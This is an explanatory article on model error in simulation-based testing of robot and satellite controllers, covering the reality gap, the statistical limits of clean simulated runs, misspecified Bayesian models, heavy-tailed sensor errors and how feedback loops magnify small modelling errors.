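# Model error in simulation-based evidence: why models of environments are always wrong and how to reason when the size of the error is unknown

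## Simulators, policies and what a simulated result claims

Simulation-based evidence about a system comes from running it in a computer model of its surroundings. Engineers train and test the controllers of robots, vehicles and satellites this way because a simulated crash damages no hardware and thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. The model always differs somewhere from the real surroundings, and the people who rely on it seldom know by how much. This difference is called model error or the reality gap.

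Suppose a team uses deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to train a controller for a small free-flying robot. The team then runs the controller in a simulator 10,000 times from random starting positions, and it never fails. How much does this show about the real robot?

This case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained such a controller for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 cm across that NASA flies inside the International Space Station. They tested it in 10,000 randomised simulated environments, using ten random seeds, and it reached its goal in about 92% of them. On hardware they could try only a few manoeuvres, first on a granite table where the robot floats on air bearings and then aboard the station.

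### The parts of a simulated test

The *state* $s$ is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including position, speed, mass, air currents and battery charge. An *action* $a$ is a command, which for Astrobee is six numbers, three for force and three for torque. The *transition model* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A controller rarely has access to the whole state. It receives an *observation* $z$, which for Astrobee consists of the robot's velocities and its distance and rotation from the goal. The *observation model* $O(z \mid s)$ gives the probability of each observation $z$ in state $s$.

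A simulator, or environment model, consists of $T_{\text{sim}}$, $O_{\text{sim}}$ and a rule for choosing starting states. The real environment has $T_{\text{real}}$ and $O_{\text{real}}$, which nobody can write down. Either $T_{\text{sim}}$ or $O_{\text{sim}}$ can be wrong while the other is right. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* varies them separately in four simulated settings, which combine simple or more accurate flight physics with perfect or noisy observations.

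The *policy* $\pi$ is the rule the controller uses to turn its observations into an action. The action changes the state, and the new state produces the next observation, so the policy and the environment form a closed loop. Without this feedback, the system runs in open loop, as when a controller replays a recorded sequence of commands.

A *reward* $r_t$ scores each step. Astrobee's reward rises as the robot nears its goal and falls when it moves too fast. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and judge the policy by its expected total:

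$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the same expected total for a run that starts in state $s$. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that contribute much to that total. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a controller to turn a small satellite towards a chosen direction with $\gamma = 0.95$ and one command per second, so the effective horizon was 20 steps, or 20 seconds. A failure rate can also be written as an expected total. If a run scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it does not, with no discounting, the expected total is the probability of failure.

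Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high $J$, and it is "deep" when the policy is a neural network with several layers. Stewart and colleagues used a common method, proximal policy optimisation. The policy network starts out flying badly, while a second network, the critic, learns to estimate the value of each state. The algorithm compares the rewards that follow an action with the critic's estimate. It then makes the action more probable in similar situations if the outcome beat the estimate, and less probable if it fell short. A limit on the size of each update keeps the policy from changing abruptly. Stewart and colleagues ran more than 10,000 rounds of this in 10,000 parallel simulated environments, so the $J$ they raised was $J_{\text{sim}}$ throughout.

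### Model error and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. One is the difference between the environments. For the transition models they write it as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

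where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the average runs over states and actions that occur in reality. A matching formula, $G_{\text{perc}}$, compares the observation models. The other quantity is the performance gap, which belongs to one particular policy:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

The survey leaves $D$ open. A convenient choice is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

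$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The second form applies when the outcomes can be listed. For example, a gripper either holds an object or drops it. If the probability of a drop is 2% in the simulator and 5% in reality, the probabilities of the two outcomes each differ by 0.03, and half the sum of those differences is 0.03. The simulated average of any score between 0 and 1 that depends only on this outcome is therefore within 0.03 of the real average.

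Total variation can be a poor measure of how much a simulator's error matters. If a rare failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in simulation and 1 in 100 in reality, the distance is only 0.0099, although the real failure is a hundred times as common. The distance can also be large when the error is tiny. If a simulator without randomness puts the robot at exactly 1.000 m and it really stops at exactly 1.001 m, the distance is 1, the maximum. If both positions instead have the same bell-shaped scatter with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the distance falls to about 0.04.

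The *per-step error* $\delta$ is the largest total variation distance between $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ over all states and actions. It is a much stricter measure than $G_{\text{dyn}}$, which is an average and depends on the policy, because different policies visit different states.

Model error can be large even when the performance gap is small. The satellite of Djebko and colleagues had reaction wheels, spinning discs whose changes of speed turn the craft. In orbit, these did not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after power-up, and near zero speed they sometimes did not respond at all. The simulator included neither behaviour. Yet the controller brought the satellite within 1° of its target in each turn of a series of seven, as it had in simulation. (The attitude readings came from the satellite's own gyroscopes, without an outside reference.) But settling in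 the same seven turns took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in the simulator, which is about twice as long on average. A performance gap is therefore always specific to a stated measure, and a small gap in pointing accuracy is no reason to expect a small gap in speed.

A simulator with a small average error can also give a badly wrong result. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of a robot that opens office drawers. The simulated drawer slides out, but the real one stalls because it has a catch and a soft-close damper that the simulated drawer lacks. Suppose a task like this takes 1,000 steps, and the simulator is exact for the first 999 but the real drawer catches on the last. The total variation distance, averaged over the real run, is only 0.001, yet the success rate is 100% in the simulator and zero in reality.

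The policy matters as much as the simulator. *Scooter-Driving Humanoid Robot* reports that a controller trained with domain randomisation (across many randomly varied versions of the simulator) succeeded in 88% of real free-driving runs. Trained without it, the controller failed every real run on the same robot and scooter. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of the real environment is neither achievable nor necessary, and that the practical goal is to reduce the performance gap.

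A real system can also perform better than its simulation. In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the real arm used 71.5 joules per reach on average, compared with 98.2 joules in successful simulated runs. This still counts as a gap because the formula takes an absolute value, though a safety engineer cares mostly about cases where reality is worse.

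### What 10,000 clean runs bound

Three kinds of uncertainty limit what a clean test shows about the real robot. The first is chance in the environment: sensor noise and starting positions vary, so the same policy can pass one run and fail the next. A failure rate describes this chance, and further testing does not remove it. The second is sampling error, which comes from having a finite number of runs and shrinks as more are added. The third is model error, which more simulated runs do not reduce.

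Published error bars on simulated results often cover only sampling error. Stewart and colleagues report that their flight controller succeeded 91.99% of the time at the robot's normal mass, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points across seeds. For 10,000 independent runs at that rate, binomial scatter would be about 0.27 points. The reported standard deviation therefore reflects the size of the test, and would be about as small if the simulator's physics were badly wrong.

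When a test produces no failures at all, there is no scatter to measure, and a simple formula takes over. If the probability of failure per run is $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, 10,000 simulated runs without a failure put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the simulated failure rate. If the rate were any higher, 10,000 runs would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and warned that a complication absent from a series of patients may still occur. Fewer runs give a looser limit. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), on controllers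 for skid-steer loaders, reports the average discounted reward and the share of failed runs over 300 simulated episodes per controller; 300 episodes without a failure would put the limit at 1%.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they start from the same spread of conditions as the use in question, and that the team fixed the controller before the test. The last condition is easy to break. Suppose a team tests 50 separately trained controllers on 10,000 runs each, and every controller has a true simulated failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Any one of them has a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 92%. If the team keeps that controller and quotes its 10,000 runs without a failure, it overstates its evidence, and it needs a fresh set of runs. *Physical AI* makes the same point about real robots, where trials used to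 select a policy cannot also certify it.

Even if a robot never fails in 10,000 simulated trials, the result bounds only its simulated failure rate, $p_{\text{sim}}$. The probability of that result is $(1-p_{\text{sim}})^{10{,}000}$, which does not include the real failure rate, $p_{\text{real}}$. Without an assumption about how the simulator relates to the robot, the data are equally compatible with a robot that never fails in reality and one that always does. *Physical AI* states that raw simulated success rates cannot provide a valid confidence interval on real performance.

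### The premise about model error

With the missing claim written in, the inference from simulator to robot looks like this:

1. The controller had no failures in $n$ independent simulated runs, so with 95% confidence $p_{\text{sim}} \le 3/n$.
2. For this controller, under the conditions of use, the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most $\varepsilon$.
3. Therefore, with 95% confidence, $p_{\text{real}} \le 3/n + \varepsilon$.

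The logic is sound, and the only difficult part is the second line. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, then 300 clean runs give an upper limit of 2% on the real failure rate, 10,000 give 1.03%, and a million give 1.0003%. After the first few thousand runs, more runs barely lower the limit. The 95% applies only to the sampling in the first line, so if the second line is false, the conclusion has no confidence level.

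People often leave the second line unstated. Stewart and colleagues write that they believe their other simulated results would have held up on the space station if there had been time to test them there. They may well be right, but their belief rests on the few manoeuvres that succeeded on hardware and on what they know about the physics. The size of the simulated test doesn't strengthen either of these grounds. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to state such grounds explicitly.

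All 30 hardware reaches in *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* ended within tolerance. Taken alone, these trials put the real failure rate below about 10%. That limit is more than 300 times looser than the one from 10,000 simulated runs, but it applies to the real robot rather than the simulated one.

Testing a controller in a second simulator is easier than testing it on the real machine, but it provides weaker evidence. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) reports that a controller called iCEM held up when moved between simulators, but its success rate dropped drastically across 100 real trials. In certain arm positions, its commands sometimes failed to move the hydraulics. Two simulators can omit the same effect, in which case their agreement is no evidence about it. Randomising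 a simulator's settings has the same limit, because it doesn't add effects that the simulator leaves out.

Measuring parts of a system carefully supports the premise for those parts. Djebko and colleagues checked their satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to being turned) against flight data. The final values were within 2.5% of the design estimates, and training had varied them by 15% either way. They also recorded sensor noise in a vacuum chamber and built it into the simulator. They therefore had good reason to expect the simulator's error on inertia and sensor noise to be small. They had not varied the delay in the reaction wheels, which they discovered in orbit.

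## Why every model of an environment is wrong by an unknown amount

The delay in the satellite's reaction wheels, which its engineers discovered only in orbit, is one of many causes of the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues trace the gap to more than twenty causes in a robot's physics, sensors, motors and software. Engineers can reduce many of these with more measurement or computing time, but they cannot reduce some because they do not know those causes exist.

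### Where the errors come from

Contact is among the hardest things to simulate. When a cube hits a table, both surfaces deform, and the cube may stick, slip or leave the surface within a few milliseconds. Solving the full equations is slow and sometimes unstable, so physics engines (the programs that calculate simulated motion) simplify them. *CLASH* (2026) describes two common shortcuts. One replaces the round cone of possible friction forces with a flat-sided approximation, so friction may no longer line up with the direction of sliding. The other lets solid objects overlap slightly and then pushes them apart, as if they had springs on their surfaces. Such shortcuts can decide the result of a test. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports that in simulated benchmarks a robot often puts an object in the right place, the contact solver then ejects it, and the benchmark records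 a failure. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations fail in the same way.

A model with the right equations can still have the wrong parameters. Friction between tyre and road, for example, changes with rain, temperature and surface. Lin and Sun (2025) note in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the driving simulator CARLA renders detailed scenes but reproduces these changes poorly, and that policies trained in it become unreliable on slippery roads.

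Numerical integration adds an error of its own, because a computer moves time forward in steps. The simplest method, Euler's, assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during each step. For a pendulum making small swings without friction, one Euler step of length $h$ changes the energy $E$ to

$$E_{\text{new}} = (1+\omega^2h^2)\,E_{\text{old}}$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the period. With a period of 1.06 seconds and 180 steps per second, the energy grows by only 0.1% per step, but after ten seconds it is seven times too large. Steps a tenth as long cut the excess to about 22% and take ten times the computing. Physics engines use better methods, and they still drift. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GAUGE*, recorded real objects with motion-capture cameras and rebuilt the scenes in three engines. Over 3,000 recorded frames of an undamped pendulum, Isaac Sim lost 3.4%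 of the energy and Genesis gained 4.1%.

Simulated sensors and motors are simpler than real ones. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view, becomes less precise with range and loses data at the edges of objects, but many simulators add bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise of a fixed size to every reading. In most simulators, motors also deliver the commanded torque instantly, whereas real motors lag behind the command and their drive electronics add a further delay of hundreds of microseconds.

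A battery's voltage drops when a robot accelerates hard, and drops further when the cells are cold or old. Motor torque falls with it, so a jump that works on a full charge may fall short an hour later. Aljalbout and colleagues say that simulators rarely include this, because the voltage depends on the battery's whole history. Wear has a similar effect over months, as gears loosen and a joint develops more play than it had when engineers measured it.

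People are even harder to model. Simulators usually represent them as figures that follow preset paths and react in a few simple ways. If simulated pedestrians always step around a delivery robot, the simulation leaves out people who might stop in front of it to take a photograph.

Finally, models omit effects that nobody thought to include, such as the catch in the office drawer. Lin and Sun describe a robot that walks on snow and on dry ground. Its observed state can be the same on both, but the same action then leads to different next states because the state description leaves out the surface.

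### Parameter error and structural error

Write the simulator as $T_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers, such as masses and friction coefficients. If some setting $\theta^*$ would reproduce the real environment and the team has used a different one, the simulator has parameter error. Better measurements can remove it. Structural error is what remains at the best setting:

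$$\min_{\theta} D(T_\theta, T_{\text{real}}) > 0$$

The missing catch is a structural error, and so is a pendulum model without damping.

A simulator can reproduce the form of a motion but get the numbers wrong. Its output can then look convincing but be useless for timing a catch. Wang and colleagues also tested video world models, neural networks that generate a video of what happens next from a starting image. In videos from two of them, Wan-2.2 and Genie 3, the pendulum's motion fitted the equation of an oscillation almost perfectly, but the periods were 1.93 and 1.90 seconds, compared with 1.06 seconds for the real pendulum. For a falling ball, the best model produced an acceleration of 1.84 m/s², less than a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity.

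The opposite case, where accurate parameter values don't make up for errors in a model's form, is more troublesome. Wang and colleagues gave the three physics engines measured values for friction, bounciness and stiffness. For a bouncing rubber ball, the best engine's trajectory was still 15.6 times as far from the average real trajectory as a typical real trial was. This doesn't prove that all of the error is structural, since the team left the engines' other settings at their defaults, and tuning them might have removed part of it.

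In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) tuned friction, stiffness and damping in three simulators to best reproduce 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. A tilt test had put the real friction coefficient at 0.18, but the best-fitting values were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. If wrong parameters had been the only problem, these three values should have been similar. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each simulator may need its own value to make up for effects that it leaves out.

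Acosta and colleagues could tune away MuJoCo's extra error on a single cube toss, but found no setting that did so across all the tosses. Even after fitting, the average position error was between 13.5% and 25.1% of the cube's width. A fitted parameter can therefore hide a model's structural error on the data used to fit it, but there is no reason to expect it to do so for a different motion.

They found another structural error when they simulated landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot. On some jumps it landed on the backs of its feet, and the simulated robot then twisted more than the real one. A likely reason is that a real foot touches the ground over an area and can resist twisting, while both simulators represented each contact as a point, which cannot resist twisting at any setting of friction or stiffness.

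### What validation data leave open

Engineers can compare a simulator with reality, but they learn the size of its error only for the states and actions in the comparison, which a policy chose.

Cassie's feet never slipped in the recorded jumps, so the simulators reproduced the jumps about equally well over a wide range of friction coefficients, and the data are little help in determining which value is right. A policy that makes the robot turn sharply on a polished floor would depend on that value. In Wang and colleagues' tests with satin, Isaac Sim's error was 0.73 times the typical variation between real trials when the cloth was slowly stretched, but 128 times when it was flung. A team that had validated the simulator only on stretching would badly underestimate its error on flinging, even with good data.

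Suppose a simulator is exact in every state the first policy visited, and a new policy spends 5% of its steps in other states. The new policy's average total variation error per step could be anything from 0 to 0.05, and the old data do not narrow that range. Even 0.05 may not be small, since a single wrong step was enough to ruin the drawer task. The per-step error $\delta$ is even harder to determine because it is a maximum over all states and actions. Tests can give a lower bound on $\delta$, but an upper bound requires an assumption about the untested states, for instance that the error changes smoothly from one state to the next.

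Agreement on the tested cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made this argument in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, when American agencies were using computer models to assess a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They use "verify" to mean showing that a model is true. This is possible in mathematics, where everything relevant is stated, but not for natural systems, which are open, so something outside the model can always affect the result. Predicting the data doesn't show that a model is correct, because an incorrect model can predict them too. Similarly, if someone promises to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home does not show that it is raining. A match *confirms* a model, meaning that it makes the model more probable, and many varied matches confirm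 it more strongly.

Oreskes and colleagues give two reasons why a model that matches observations can still be wrong. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel each other without anyone noticing. Calibration, the adjustment of parameters until the output fits the observations, makes both more likely. They cite a review of five groundwater models whose forecasts other scientists later compared with what happened. None of the forecasts was accurate. In such cases, they write, the modellers had typically misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in it.

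Testing the physics engine separately avoids some of this confusion. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) argues that success on a task is a poor measure of an engine because it mixes the solver's errors with those of the hardware and the policy. It instead compares engines with exact solutions for simple motions, such as an object under a constant force. Oreskes and colleagues would call this benchmarking, and they point out that it can show that the program solves the equations but not whether the equations describe the world. An engine could pass every such test and still leave out the catch on a real drawer.

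### Confidence in the closest wrong model

More data from the real system can often correct parameter error. Bayesian inference, a standard method of learning parameters, gives each value of $\theta$ a starting probability (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that value (the likelihood), and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one value matches reality, the resulting *posterior* distribution normally concentrates around it as data accumulate.

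Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens when no value does. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Let $g$ be the real distribution of the data and $p_\theta$ the model's. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the model is from reality:

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim g}\left[\ln\frac{g(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\right]$$

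It is zero only if the two agree. After $n$ independent observations, the posterior probabilities of two values $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ compare as follows:

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{\pi(\theta_1\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}{\pi(\theta_2\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta_2})-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta_1})$$

If $\theta_1$ is even slightly closer to reality, the ratio in its favour grows exponentially with $n$. The formula contains only the difference between the two divergences, so this happens even when both are large. Berk showed that the posterior ends up confined to a limited set of values. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a much wider class of models that the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest divergence.

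Coin tosses show how strong this false confidence can be. Suppose a model allows only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time, and the real coin is fair, so both candidates are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds for the 80% coin are $4^{10}$, about a million to one. A fair coin produces an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, in more than a third of such series. The odds don't settle with further tosses and can later favour the other coin just as strongly. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a two-candidate model of this kind and notes that the posterior does settle on 80% if the real coin lands heads 60% of the time.

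The same thing happens less visibly with a physical model. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fitted a straight line to noisy points from a sine curve, using 15, 50 and then 250 points. The uncertainty band around the line narrowed each time, even though no straight line can follow the curve.

When the model is right, a 95% Bayesian interval from a large sample contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. When the model is misspecified, the real percentage can be arbitrarily far from the stated one, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020). Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not reduce the effect of a misspecified model.

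One remedy raises the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less and the posterior stays wider. White and colleagues point out that the posterior can still narrow around a poor model as data accumulate. Another remedy adds an unknown discrepancy term to the simulator's output.

### A tail that 200 samples can miss

The closest wrong model can fit ordinary data well and fail badly on rare events. Consider a sensor whose errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the Gaussian. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}$, so dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives it the same variance as a standard Gaussian. The probability of an error of more than five standard deviations in either direction is then

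$$P_{\text{Gauss}}(|X|>5) \approx 5.7\times10^{-7}$$

$$P_{t}(|X|>5) = 1-\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\arctan 5+\frac{5}{26}\right) \approx 0.0032$$

or about 6 in 10 million for the Gaussian and 0.3% for the Student-t, which is more than 5,000 times as much.

Suppose that engineers record 200 errors from this sensor. The probability that none of them exceeds five standard deviations is $(1-0.0032)^{200}$, or about 52%. So about half the time, the data contain no example of the event on which the two models differ most. The engineers would need more than 900 readings for a 95% chance of seeing one.

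Fitting a Gaussian to more readings does not help. The Gaussian with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real error distribution has the same mean and variance as that distribution. The posterior therefore converges to the correct standard deviation of 1, but the fitted model still gives the large errors a probability of 6 in 10 million.

If a robot takes 1,000 steps per run and fails whenever a sensor reading is off by more than five standard deviations, about 0.06% of runs fail in a simulator with Gaussian noise. With the real sensor, 96% fail, assuming independent errors.

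A statistical test of the whole shape of the data would often distinguish these two curves with 200 readings, because they also differ near the middle, but it could not detect every heavy tail. Suppose a sensor has perfectly Gaussian errors except that it returns a nonsense value 0.3% of the time. In that case, 55% of samples of 200 readings would contain no nonsense values and would be exactly Gaussian. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) makes the more general point that tests can establish that a model is misspecified but cannot make certain that it is well specified.

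Jewson notes that statisticians have traditionally guarded against outliers by replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t. This is usually more cautious, but it is still an assumption about events mostly absent from the data. Jewson cites later work in which even the Student-t's tails were sometimes too light.

### Adequate for a stated purpose

One could object that this is trivial, since every map and every engineering equation leaves something out and bridges still stand. The statistician George Box, who wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong, concluded that scientists should look for what is importantly wrong. On this view, the useful question is whether a model is adequate for a given purpose.

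There is good evidence that a simulator can contain errors and still be accurate enough for its purpose. Acosta and colleagues found that, despite their errors, all three simulators reproduced the bulk of the cube's motion, and that Drake and MuJoCo closely matched how Cassie's body slowed down on landing. They concluded that simulators can be suitable for designing and checking controllers that involve impacts. When Wang and colleagues tested Isaac Sim on a metal cube sliding on a turntable, its error was only 0.17 times the typical variation between real trials, which is accurate enough for most purposes involving such a turntable.

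Whether a simulator is accurate enough depends on the claim, however. In Drake, the simulated cube was on average within about 1.4 cm of the real one, which may be enough to predict roughly where it comes to rest. But on some tosses the simulated cube slid while the real one bounced and settled on a different face, so the simulator would be a poor basis for predicting which face ends up on top. The accuracy needed also depends on the policy. A satin model that is accurate enough for a robot that pulls cloth slowly is useless for one that flings it.

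Some of the scientists working on Yucca Mountain had proposed that a model need only be adequate for its purpose, which in their case was to show compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues were wary of this standard because it assumes that the regulations are themselves adequate. The same scientists considered it wasteful to test a model under conditions that the regulations did not cover, since a failure there might lead people to reject a model that was good enough for the job. Oreskes and colleagues agreed that this could happen, but argued that success in varied conditions supports a model's basic assumptions and that failures help to show where it stops working.

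Their side of the argument is stronger for a learned controller, because nobody knows in advance exactly which states the controller will visit, and retraining changes them. Still, "this simulator is adequate for this policy and this claim" is a much weaker statement than "this simulator is correct". It can be true of a model with large errors, as long as they barely affect the result. It is also a factual claim that could be false, so it needs its own evidence. For the robot with 10,000 clean runs, it is the premise that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most $\varepsilon$.

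## How feedback can magnify a small model error

The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on the control loop as well as the simulator. In a closed loop, an error in the result of one action alters the next action, so a small error can build up into an oscillation that ends in a crash. Feedback can also nearly cancel a large error. For simple systems, engineers can calculate which will happen.

### Gain, delay and stability

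Suppose the water in a shower is $x_t$ degrees too hot after $t$ seconds, and each second someone turns the tap far enough to cool it by $Kx_t$ degrees. The number $K$ is the *gain*, the strength of the correction relative to the error:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - Kx_t$$

At a gain of 1.5, every correction overshoots, but an error of 10 degrees still shrinks toward zero: 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 and so on. The loop is *stable*, meaning it settles after a disturbance. It is stable at any gain between 0 and 2.

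Now suppose a longer pipe delays each correction by one second:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - Kx_{t-1}$$

With the longer pipe, the same gain of 1.5 turns a steady error of 10 degrees into successive errors of −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25 degrees. Some corrections arrive after the error has changed sign and make it worse. The loop is now stable only at gains below 1. Without feedback, the delay would be harmless, because someone who set the tap once and left it alone would get the same temperature a second later.

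A loop's *stability margins* measure how close it is to this limit. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the gain can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the *delay margin* is the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate. The *phase margin* expresses the tolerable lag as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle of oscillation. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) notes that a change in gain can represent an actuator that is stronger or weaker than the model assumes. Delays arise in sensing, computing and sending data. At a gain of 0.5, the shower with the short pipe tolerates either a fourfold increase in gain or two extra seconds of delay. At a gain of 1.5, it tolerates an increase of only a third, and one extra second of delay makes it unstable.

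### Two models that look alike until the loop closes

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, compare two models that differ by a short lag:

$$P_1(s)=\frac{100}{s+1},\qquad P_2(s)=\frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}$$

These are transfer functions, a shorthand for differential equations in which $s$ stands for the rate of change. $P_1$ means $dy/dt=-y+100u$, so when the input $u$ is constant, the output $y$ rises towards $100u$ and covers about 63% of the remaining distance every second. $P_2$ adds two lags of 0.025 seconds each, like those a motor or sensor might introduce.

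In open loop the two are hard to tell apart. If the input jumps from 0 to 1, both outputs rise smoothly to 100 and never differ by more than about 4.5. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a worked example from an open-source software project, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the response of $P_1$. With that noise, it would be very difficult to tell which model fits the data better.

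Unit feedback closes the loop by making the input the difference between a target $r$ and the output, $u=r-y$. Each root $\lambda$ of the loop's characteristic equation contributes a term that grows or shrinks as $e^{\lambda t}$, so the loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part. For $P_1$ the equation is $s+101=0$. Its only root is −101, so the loop settles within a few hundredths of a second.

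For $P_2$, with a general gain $k$ in place of 100, the equation is $(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2+k=0$, or

$$0.000625\,s^3+0.050625\,s^2+1.05\,s+(1+k)=0$$

The Routh test gives the answer without solving it. A cubic $a_3s^3+a_2s^2+a_1s+a_0$ with positive coefficients has only stable roots if $a_2a_1>a_3a_0$. Here this requires

$$0.050625\times1.05>0.000625\,(1+k),\qquad\text{so}\qquad k<84.05$$

The gain is 100, so the loop is unstable. Solving the cubic gives an oscillation of about seven cycles per second that doubles in size roughly every half second.

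The cause is the same as in the shower. Any oscillation in the output returns through the loop with some lag, and the controller subtracts it. If the lag reaches half a cycle, subtracting the wave amounts to adding it. In $P_1$ the lag never exceeds a quarter of a cycle. In $P_2$ the lag reaches half a cycle at about 6.5 cycles per second, where the loop multiplies the wave by 1.19 on each pass, so the wave grows.

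The open-loop test doesn't reveal this because it mostly shows how the models respond to slow changes. When the input completes one cycle about every six seconds, the outputs of $P_1$ and $P_2$ differ by 5%. At 6.5 cycles per second they differ by 112%, but both models respond so weakly to such fast inputs that the difference is hardly visible on a scale of 0 to 100. The difference matters under feedback because the controller reacts to fast changes as well as slow ones.

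Under unit feedback, $P_1$ tolerates any increase in gain but only about 0.016 seconds of extra delay. That small delay margin is a warning, because the two missing lags act roughly like a delay of 0.05 seconds. If the controller multiplies the error by 0.2 before acting on it, the tolerable delay in $P_1$ rises to about 0.08 seconds. JuliaControl reports that this gentler controller also stabilises $P_2$, with a gain margin above 4 and a phase margin of 47°.

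A large open-loop difference can also disappear. Åström and Murray's other pair consists of $P_1$ and

$$P_3(s)=\frac{100}{s-1}$$

which means $dy/dt=y+100u$. With a constant input of 1, the output of $P_3$ runs away, reaching about 14,700 after five seconds while that of $P_1$ is at 99. Under unit feedback, $P_1$ becomes $dy/dt=-101y+100r$ and $P_3$ becomes $dy/dt=-99y+100r$. For a target of 1, they settle at 0.990 and 1.010 at almost the same speed. A validation test that compared the open-loop outputs would reject $P_3$ as a stand-in for $P_1$ and accept $P_2$, and for a controller with unit feedback both decisions would be wrong.

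### A distance between models in closed loop

The *ν-gap* (nu-gap), or Vinnicombe metric, measures how far apart two models are for the purposes of feedback. It runs from 0 to 1:

$$\delta_\nu(P_1,P_2)=\max_{\omega}\frac{|P_1(i\omega)-P_2(i\omega)|}{\sqrt{\left(1+|P_1(i\omega)|^2\right)\left(1+|P_2(i\omega)|^2\right)}}$$

The complex number $P(i\omega)$ gives a model's gain and lag for an oscillation of frequency $\omega$. The denominator shrinks any difference at frequencies where both gains are large, since feedback corrects such differences well. Where both gains are small, the numerator is small too. The distance therefore depends mainly on frequencies where the gain is near 1. (The formula holds only if the two models also pass a test that compares certain unstable roots. If they fail it, the distance is 1.)

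The ν-gap is 0.89 between $P_1$ and $P_2$ but only 0.02 between $P_1$ and $P_3$, according to JuliaControl. Åström and Murray print 0.98 for the first gap, although their own formula gives 0.89. Both 0.89 and 0.98 are far above one third, the limit that Glenn Vinnicombe, who developed the metric, recommended for reasonable robustness.

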